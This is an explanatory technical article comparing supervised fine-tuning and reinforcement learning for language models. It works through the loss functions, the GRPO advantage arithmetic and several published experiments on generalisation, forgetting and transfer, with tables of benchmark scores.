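# Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generalisation in language models

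## The two training methods and four meanings of generalisation

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast collection of documents from the tokens before it. The resulting model answers questions badly, even though it continues documents well, so developers train it further, mostly with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in finished answers written by people or by another model. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

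Many practitioners treat SFT as the quick way to give a model new knowledge, and RL as the way to teach it skills that carry over to new problems. In 2025, Chu and colleagues summarised part of this view as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". If the view is right, a developer who wants both new knowledge and transferable skills needs both methods, and has to decide whether to run them one after the other or combine them in one objective. If it holds only under some conditions, better SFT data may be able to achieve the same results as much of the expensive RL that developers now run.

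Most developers of reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before they answer, use both SFT and RL. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the clearest published recipe is DeepSeek-R1's. It has four stages: SFT on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples, large-scale RL on problems with checkable answers, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and more RL. There are exceptions. Lambert lists Mistral's Magistral as trained with RL alone, and LLM360's K2-V2 as post-trained with SFT only.

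### The two objectives

SFT minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(n)}\mid x^{(n)}\big)$$

The dataset holds $N$ demonstrations, and the $n$-th pairs a prompt $x^{(n)}$ with an answer $y^{(n)}$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, given a prompt $x$, would write exactly the answer $y$. Since a model writes one token at a time, that probability is a product:

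$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the answer's $T$ tokens, and the probability of each depends on the prompt and on everything written before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token of the demonstration adds its own term to the loss. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11; a token it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pulls hardest where the demonstration departs from what the model would have written. As Lambert points out, this is the same loss as in pretraining. The data differ, and developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

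RL maximises an expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{y}\,r\big(x^{(n)},y\big)\,\pi_\theta\big(y\mid x^{(n)}\big)$$

The dataset now holds $N$ prompts and no answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The inner sum runs over every answer the model could write, each weighted by its probability. In most of the work on reasoning, the reward comes from a program that returns 1 if the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The important change is that $y$ now comes from the model instead of a demonstration. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two objectives and rewrites the SFT gradient as an RL gradient with an unusual built-in reward.

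To increase $J$, the training program samples answers and follows the policy gradient, which is the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. Using the raw reward works poorly because an answer with reward 1 gets the same weight whether the problem was trivial or nearly impossible. Practical algorithms replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected.

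### GRPO in numbers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, estimates the expected reward by sampling several answers to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts (complete sampled answers) with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

with $\bar r$ the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation.

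Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx 0.43$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a sound first step in a wrong solution is penalised along with the later mistake. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount at once, and in its standard form adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

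The figures depend slightly on how the standard deviation is computed. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size $G$, as above, while *ThinkPrior* (2026) divides by $G-1$, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. Whether to divide by the standard deviation at all matters more. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate $p$, a correct rollout's advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so a lone success among eight gets +2.65. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) drops the division because this quantity grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping it, because the problems a model barely solves, which may be the most useful for training, then get less weight.

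If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens when all eight are right. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the chance of an all-wrong group is $(1-p)^G$, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out. At $p=0.25$ and eight rollouts that is 10%. At $p=0.02$ it is 85%. (The weights can still move a little, since any separate penalty for drifting from the reference model stays active, as *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) notes.)

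*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two GRPO variants over many checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and relative performance. This correlation is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because a model that is worse for any reason will fail more problems outright. The arithmetic is not in doubt, though, and developers plan around it. Lambert reports that many teams filter their problems before RL, keeping those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

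### What each signal carries

An SFT demonstration of a thousand tokens gives a thousand corrections, all towards the same solution. If the demonstration solves an equation by substitution, the loss favours substitution at each step, and an equally good solution by elimination becomes less likely because probabilities must sum to one. RL with a pass-or-fail check gives only one score for a thousand-token answer, but it scores several different answers, and any method that reaches the right result becomes more likely.

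*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, states that RL conveys a roughly fixed number of bits of information per answer, regardless of the answer's length, while training on a teacher's tokens conveys an amount that grows with length. It compares RL to playing whole games of chess without a coach and learning only who won, and imitating a teacher to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will seldom reach.

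*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole classification on where the training text comes from, which is the second half of that analogy. Training is on-policy when the current model produced the text, as when it learns from its own marked attempts at an exam, and off-policy when the text has another source, such as a textbook's solutions. Off-policy text can contain things the model would never have written, but the model then practises continuing text from another source, whereas in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. The boundary is blurred in practice because large RL systems often update on rollouts that a slightly older version of the model wrote.

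Three measurements recur in the evidence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a base model (the model before the training in question) answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.37 with the trained model as $P$ and 0.51 with the base model as $P$. The direction also affects what the divergence penalises. When the trained model is $P$, the usual choice for a penalty in RL, the divergence penalises it for favouring answers to which the base model gave low probability. When the base model is $P$, the divergence penalises the trained model for giving low probability to answers that the base model favoured.

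Entropy, $-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$, measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. In the same example, it falls from 0.69 to 0.33.

The third measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. One model might solve every problem one time in ten, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 10% at pass@1, but at pass@16 the first reaches about 81% and the second stays at 10%. GRPO can improve the first model a lot but can't improve the second, because the answers in each of the second model's groups are either all correct or all wrong. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls prompts on which no sampled answer passes the check "zero-hit".

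### Four things called generalisation

Much of the disagreement over SFT and RL comes from one word covering four different outcomes.

The narrowest meaning of generalisation is success on changed versions of the trained task. For example, a model learns a card game under one scoring rule and is tested under another. A broader meaning is transfer to other subjects, as when a model trained on mathematics is tested on law. As an example of such transfer, Lambert reports that developers of several models, including Magistral and Xiaomi's MiMo-VL, found that reasoning training on text alone improved results on tasks involving images. Authors tend to call both kinds of test out-of-distribution (OOD), but a method can pass one kind and fail the other.

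Retention means keeping the abilities the base model had; its opposite is forgetting. It is easy to misreport as transfer. In the Tülu 3 recipe, an open set of post-training methods, the RL stage used only mathematics prompts, and the model kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks. Lambert correctly cites this as a case of RL not damaging general abilities, but it does not show that mathematics training improved them.

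The last outcome is room to improve under later RL, which can differ widely between models with the same test score. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) showed this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and an artificial arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems asked for the result of a chain of operations, others for the unknown starting value. One model saw only demonstrations that worked forwards, another only demonstrations that worked backwards, and a third a random mixture. After SFT, all three scored about 80% on problems of two to five steps. Each then went through RL, using GRPO, on problems of six to nine steps. On these longer problems, the mixture model scored above 95%, while the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. During RL, the mixture model learned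 which method suited which problem, but the other two had only one method to use. The experiment used one small model and a made-up task, so it gives little indication of how large the effect is elsewhere.

An invented example shows how much the four outcomes can differ. Two teams train the same base model to calculate parking charges from a printed tariff. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

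| Test | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges under the trained tariff | 30 | 95 | 92 |
| Charges under a tariff with different rules | 28 | 20 | 85 |
| Chemistry word problems | 50 | 57 | 50 |
| Translating letters into Spanish | 80 | 79 | 55 |
| Different tariffs again, after the same extra RL | – | 93 | 86 |

A study that reported only one row of the table could favour either model, depending on the row. On changed versions of the task, Model B does much better than Model A, which is worse than before training. Taken alone, this result suggests that B generalises and A memorises. But B has also lost much of its Spanish, and learning the parking task has not improved its chemistry. Further RL helps B little, because its entropy has fallen so low that its eight attempts at a problem are nearly identical. They are all right or all wrong, which leaves little difference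 between them for GRPO to use. Model A's attempts still vary, and the extra RL corrects its weakness.

### New knowledge and easier recall

The other half of the common view is that SFT puts in new knowledge. Knowledge injection is training that makes a model able to state or use facts it could not produce before, as opposed to training that makes known facts easier to recall. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, says Canberra three times in ten and Sydney otherwise. Training that raises Canberra to ten in ten improves recall, because the model already had the fact. But if the question is the four-digit code to an office door, which appears nowhere in the pretraining text, the model can only guess, with one chance in ten thousand per attempt. Training that enables it to give the code is knowledge injection.

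With a pass-or-fail reward, most groups of eight rollouts for Canberra will contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO has something to reinforce. For the door code, the chance that at least one of eight guesses is right is about 0.08%, so almost every group yields zero advantage. A single demonstration, by contrast, contains all four digits. Zhao and colleagues distinguish more generally between making a useful behaviour reachable and improving what the model can already reach. In their account, SFT can do either, and RL with strong enough guidance can sometimes give the model access to reasoning it could hardly reach before.

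Telling injection from recall requires testing the model before training, with many samples and several phrasings of the question, and allowing for lucky guesses. Thinking Machines tested the open model Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, which the model had certainly never seen. Before fine-tuning, the model still scored 18% on a quiz about them, which shows how much guessing can contribute. After fine-tuning on the documents alone, it scored 43%, but its score on a standard test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. The same run therefore achieved injection but failed at retention. Thinking Machines also claims, without a direct test, that RL "cannot teach new knowledge well". The door-code arithmetic supports this claim only for rewards that check a final answer and give the model no other hint of what the answer is.

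## The experiments behind the claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

The claim comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a January 2025 paper in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and tested it on altered versions of both. This open model from Meta has 11 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text.

### Changed rules and changed pictures

In GeneralPoints, a card game designed for the study, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. Every hand has at least one solution. The prompt gives the values of the face cards. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the OOD test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one face card.

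For example, a hand might contain an ace, a three, a king and a six, with the ace counting as 1. Under the training rule the king is 10, and 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 solves the hand. Under the test rule the king is 13, and the same formula gives 13 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 33. A model that keeps writing 10 for the king also fails, because the checking program accepts only the cards' values under the test rule. A correct solution needs a different combination, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24.

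A model can therefore fail this hand by ignoring the new rule, or by applying it but not finding a solution with card values it never saw in training. Chu and colleagues print a failed answer to this hand in which the model correctly reads the king as 13 but offers (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which is 34. Both kinds of failure lower the success rate equally, although only ignoring the rule looks like memorisation. The printed prompt also contradicts itself. It gives the king as 13 at the top, but its description of the output format still counts face cards as 10. This may be a mistake in the figure, but if the real test prompts contained the same line, it would account for some of the errors.

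In the other task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through street views of real cities, choosing an action at each point along the route. During training, it turns by naming one of eight compass directions. The OOD test replaces these with "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

Each task has a text-only version and a version with images, which are also used to test how well the model handles visual changes. In the card game, the model trains on black suits and then plays with red ones. In V-IRL, it trains on routes from a set of 1,000 in New York and then follows 18 routes across nine cities.

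Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT, then trained one copy of that checkpoint with more SFT on expert answers and another with RL. The RL used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a separate trained model. In the card game, a correct equation earned 5 points, a legal equation with the wrong total lost 1, and an equation with numbers not on the cards lost 2. After a wrong answer, the checking program added its result to the prompt and the model tried again, with a limit of five attempts in the card game and two in navigation.

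The OOD results, in per cent, were:

| OOD test | Shared starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game with images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, relative directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game with images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
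| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every score, which is unusually consistent, but the sizes of the changes need more careful interpretation. After RL, the model still failed about 85% of hands in the card game under the new rule, even with five attempts at each.

The most quoted figure, the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, has a fairly mundane explanation. In the printed examples, a turning instruction includes both kinds of direction, as in "turn right to face northwest". The training rule requires the model to answer "northwest", and the test rule requires "right". In the failure that Chu and colleagues show, the model answers "northwest" although the prompt no longer lists it as an option, and they report that such errors became more frequent as SFT continued. Two wrong attempts end an episode, and the example routes open with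 a turn, so a model with this habit would score close to zero without reaching the later steps. This is a real failure to follow a changed instruction, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can still navigate.

The navigation scores under the new rule are also accuracies per step. If errors were independent, a ten-step route would succeed about 43% of the time at 91.8% per step, but almost never at 45%. Chu and colleagues did find that, with images and relative directions, neither method completed more than 1% of routes. The three percentages for the other cities match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18. SFT's loss there may therefore be a single route, but RL's gain is large, and its score beat the benchmark's previous best of 44.0%.

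In the card game with images, SFT also failed on the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried ten more configurations, and none showed a rising trend beyond 30% success. RL improved the model's recognition of the cards, and SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards. This experiment is a poor test of whether SFT generalises, because the model had not learned the task it was trained on.

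### SFT against SFT followed by RL

The left-hand column shows the scores of a model that had already been through SFT, so the experiment compares further SFT with RL from that starting point. The initial SFT was necessary to stabilise the output format. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, unstructured replies, in one case a Python program to search for the solution, and the checking program could not find an answer in them to reward.

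Too much SFT was also a problem. Chu and colleagues started one RL run from a checkpoint so overfitted that its accuracy under the new navigation rule was below 1%, and RL did not restore that accuracy.

The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still treats the question as settled, and says that SFT in the text navigation task destroyed spatial reasoning the base model already had. But the model had already been through an initial round of SFT when it scored 80.8%, before further SFT lowered the score, so some of that skill may have come from SFT.

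The two branches had equal compute, which Chu and colleagues estimated as follows:

$$C_{\text{SFT}}=6N(D_0+D_{\text{SFT}}),\qquad C_{\text{RL}}=6N(D_0+D_{\text{RL}})+2N\lambda D_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D_0$ the number of tokens in the initial SFT, and $D_{\text{SFT}}$ and $D_{\text{RL}}$ the numbers of tokens in the two branches. The last term is the compute used to generate rollouts, and $\lambda$ is about 6 for the card game. Each RL training token therefore takes $6N+12N=18N$ FLOPs, against $6N$ for SFT. At equal compute, SFT trains on about three times as many tokens as RL, all under a single rule. The extra tokens probably hurt its OOD scores, which fell as training continued.

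RL's gains also depended on the number of attempts allowed per hand. In the text card game, at the same compute, RL improved the OOD score by 5.99 points with ten attempts, 2.99 with five, 2.15 with three and 0.48 with one. Most of the benefit in this task therefore depended on combining RL with repeated feedback from a checker. The SFT model had learned from single correct answers, with no errors or corrections. To test whether this explained its decline, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on card-game data that included wrong attempts and the checker's messages. OOD performance still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT and not from its data.

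That is a broad conclusion from one alternative dataset. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin (2025) got SFT to match or surpass RL baselines on the same card game and on a box-pushing puzzle by using more varied prompts and including written-out reasoning in the demonstrations.

Chu and colleagues measured generalisation as success on changed versions of the trained task, which is one of the term's four meanings. They define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but their main evidence for it is the drop in OOD scores, which can have other causes.

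### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (July 2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested whether training a model only on mathematics makes it better or worse at everything else. They used SFT and RL separately to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba that had only been pretrained, on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions that included its full reasoning, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and rewarded correct answers. RL started directly from the base model, so this is a cleaner comparison of the two methods than the card game experiment.

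SFT ran for 1.5 passes over the data, to align with the 140 training steps of RL. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
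| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare examinations) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions within a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

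Both methods improved the mathematics average, from 27.7 before training to 49.8 with SFT and 53.8 with RL. SFT transferred unevenly to the four other reasoning tests, which ranged from science to healthcare. It gained almost as much as RL in science and slightly more in planning, but its programming score fell. Across the four tests, SFT averaged 45.3 and RL averaged 51.0. (The paper prints 60.0 for RL, which does not match RL's four scores.) The gap was widest on the last four tests, which Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning tasks. SFT cut the average there from 45.7 to 21.1, while RL raised it to 53.2.

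Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in an index. For each group of benchmarks they compute the average relative gain over the base model, and then divide it by the relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{g}=100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}},\qquad G_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b=1}^{n_g}\left(\frac{s_b}{s_b^{0}}-1\right)$$

Group $g$ contains $n_g$ benchmarks, $s_b$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $b$, and $s_b^{0}$ is the base model's score on the same benchmark. A positive index means the gains in mathematics came with gains elsewhere.

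The index is fragile because a low starting score inflates a relative gain. Planning rose from 10.7 to 65.4 under RL, a relative gain of 511%, which outweighs the other three reasoning tests combined. Huan and colleagues report 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT on other reasoning, but applying the formula to the scores in the table gives about 84 and 86, so by this measure the two methods transferred about equally well.

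A small gain in mathematics also distorts the index. A second SFT model, trained on solutions that the teacher wrote without a long chain of thought, scores −250 on the non-reasoning tasks, against −41 for the first SFT model, although its average on those tasks is higher (29.0 against 21.1). It improved less in mathematics, so the formula divides its losses by a smaller number.

The non-reasoning tests mainly measure retention, but it is unclear from them how much ability SFT removed. A score of 2.3% on HaluEval is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two options, which suggests that most of the answers were in a form the scoring program could not use. For comparison, Huan and colleagues include Alibaba's own finished Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without a long line of thought. It scores 70.7 on HaluEval, 44.1 on CoQA and 90.5 on IFEval without the long thought,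 but 5.5, 2.6 and 42.9 with it. The weights are the same in both cases, so the lower scores come from thinking at length and not from missing ability.

SFT on long solutions teaches the same habit. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email that had to begin by repeating the request word for word, the RL model did so, while the SFT model produced more than 3,000 repetitive tokens deliberating about the instruction. A user would count that as a failure too, but it is different from forgetting how to write an email. But long thinking can't be the whole explanation. The second SFT model, whose training solutions had no long line of thought, still scored only 3.3 on HaluEval and 5.3 on CoQA, though its score for common sense about time fell only slightly, to 66.1.

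Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released reasoning models. All nine SFT models in their main comparison had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while four of the five RL models had a positive one. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8. But seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, so they had more of that ability to lose than the RL models, which all started from base models. On IFEval, OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7, while SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. Their final scores were almost the same, but the index counts the first change as a loss and the second as a gain.

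One pair in the audit avoids this problem, because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same 232,000 problems from several subjects. RL still showed better retention in this pair, though not on every test. The model scored 31.7 on IFEval and 10.8 on HaluEval after SFT, compared with 72.0 and 55.7 after RL. But the RL model fell from 67.7 to 51.2 on common sense about time and from 10.0 to 4.8 on conversational questions.

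### More questions than in training

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine. In June 2025, Zhou, Qu and colleagues introduced *MEM1*, a method for training agents that keep a short running summary and discard everything else after each step. They joined separate questions into one task, so that the agent had to search Wikipedia for each and return all the answers together. They used RL to train the agent on tasks of two questions, starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they ran SFT on examples that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced in the same format, with tasks of one, two and three questions.

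The scores are the average number of correct answers per task. Dividing them by the number of questions gives the percentages:

| Questions per task | Correct answers, SFT | Correct answers, RL | Share correct, SFT | Share correct, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 22% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 16% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 1.5% | 27% |
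| 8 | 0.03 | 1.87 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.90 | 0% | 12% |

The SFT agent's performance collapses when the number of questions rises from four to six. The RL agent keeps working, but its accuracy per question falls steadily from the start, and going from eight questions to sixteen adds almost no correct answers.

Like the card game, this experiment tests a changed version of the trained task, here a longer one. The scoring program gives zero for the whole task if the agent returns the wrong number of answers or misplaces a formatting tag, so a single formatting habit could produce much of the sudden drop. The step limit also jumps from 6 to 20 for tasks of six questions or more, exactly where SFT fails, and a line in the prompt tells the agent how many steps remain. The RL agent faced the same conditions, so neither detail excuses the SFT agent's failure, but they make it hard to tell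 whether SFT failed to teach searching or only failed to teach a flexible output format.

SFT already did worse than RL on the trained task, with 0.43 correct answers against 0.71 on two questions, so part of the gap isn't due to generalisation. RL's lead also depended on the reward. When Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for badly formatted output, RL learned faster but ended at 0.47 on two questions, barely above SFT. Unlike Chu and colleagues, they needed no SFT before RL, because their base model produced valid actions about 55% of the time early in training, often enough for some attempts to be rewarded.

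### The claim in its exact form

In these controlled experiments, on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, RL with a checkable reward did better than SFT when rules, images or task lengths changed, and it preserved other abilities better after training on mathematics. In the card game, RL needed some SFT first. SFT on one set of expert or teacher answers did badly on changed versions of its task and on tests of everyday language, but its mathematical training transferred to science and planning about as well as RL's did. The results do not establish that SFT memorises regardless of its data, training length or starting model. Later experiments varied those conditions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the weak transfer after one pass over the data, but found that it improved with longer training. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes,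 SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that SFT generalised at least as well as RL when it had as many sampled answers to learn from and a suitable mixture of sources.

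## How the gap changes with better SFT data, longer training and equal budgets

Chu and colleagues trained their SFT models under a single fixed rule, and Huan and colleagues stopped SFT after one and a half passes over the data. Later researchers kept the SFT loss but changed the number of passes, the solutions, the prompts, and the number of answers per problem.

### Longer training

Ren and colleagues used the same two models as Huan and colleagues. Qwen3-32B wrote long solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems, all with correct final answers, and Qwen3-14B-Base trained on them for eight passes, or 640 updates. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent except for the last column:

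| Updates | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 (four passes) | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

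All four scores fell sharply in the first 20 updates and then rose again at different speeds. MATH500 was well above its starting score by update 40, but IFEval was still below its own at update 160. A researcher who stops training when the mathematics score looks good will therefore report forgetting that more training would have reversed.

The last column suggests that the dip occurred because the model learned to write at length before it learned to reach a conclusion. At update 20, many answers probably hit the 32,768-token limit. Ren and colleagues also counted phrases that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "try again". In wrong science answers, these appeared 26 times per thousand tokens at update 40 and 10 times per thousand at the end of training.

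To separate the effect of extra passes from that of extra updates, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640 and varied the rest:

| Different problems | Passes | Examples processed | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 8 | about 164,000 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| about 2,500 | 8 | about 20,500 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
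| 20,480 | 1 | about 20,500 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

The models in the last two rows took about the same compute to train. Training on 2,500 problems eight times gave better results than training on 20,480 problems once on all four tests, with a 13-point lead in science. Of the nine tests in the full comparison, the single pass led only on HaluEval. The number of updates mattered much less. An ordinary single pass, with 80 large updates, reached 44.6% in science, and splitting the same pass into 640 small updates raised that only to 46.8%.

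Training on other subjects also transfers to mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on 20,480 programming problems instead, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 60.3%.

However, some abilities may not recover. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base gained 19 points in science and 36 in programming over the eight passes, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. The learning rate matters too. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 41.6% on IFEval after two passes at a fifth of the usual rate, close to the 42.3% that Huan and colleagues measured after SFT.

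Longer training can also hurt performance. Sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which OOD scores rose and then fell, and suggests that the choice of tasks may explain the difference. Results on the card game from the original study fit this suggestion. When Lin repeated the SFT with a fixed prompt, success under changed rules typically rose briefly and then fell to near zero. Longer training seems to help when the data show worked reasoning on thousands of different problems, and to hurt when every example repeats the same rule.

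### Better solutions and stronger models

Ren and colleagues next compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples each. Three used the same mathematics problems. The first had Qwen3-32B's verified solutions with the long reasoning, and the second had the same solutions with the reasoning deleted, leaving a step-by-step summary and the answer. The third took its solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mostly short, human-written solutions, some with missing steps. The fourth set used a different task, Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its solutions contained long reasoning by Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the scores after eight passes were:

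| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Verified, with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Verified, reasoning deleted | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

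(Ren and colleagues give the base model's science score as 44.1% here and 41.8% elsewhere, so differences of two or three points on that test mean little.)

Training on NuminaMath lowered every score in the table, even in mathematics. A researcher who used only this dataset would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. Ren and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the quality of the NuminaMath solutions, but those solutions also differ from the verified summaries in authorship and style. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Chandra and colleagues in which solutions paraphrased by a language model worked better than human-written ones, even though some contained errors. The human style of the NuminaMath solutions may therefore have lowered the scores as much as their missing steps did.

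Training on Countdown raised the model's MATH500 score by nearly 14 points, even though the game contains almost no mathematical knowledge. The model can't have learned geometry or algebra from it. More likely, it learned to search, check and backtrack, and applied those habits to mathematics it already knew from pretraining. InternLM2.5-20B-Base, a larger model that starts out weaker at mathematics, gained less than one point on MATH500 from the same data.

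Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the smallest model that Ren and colleagues trained on the verified long solutions, mostly did not benefit. Its scores fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500, from 9.1% to 7.0% in programming and from 14.3% to 9.4% in science, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Its science answers still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training, so many probably hit the token limit before reaching a conclusion. In one printed example, the model identifies the right candidates early, then repeats "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it runs out of tokens. The model did improve from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 41.8% to 59.4% on HaluEval, so Ren and colleagues go too far in describing its gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks.

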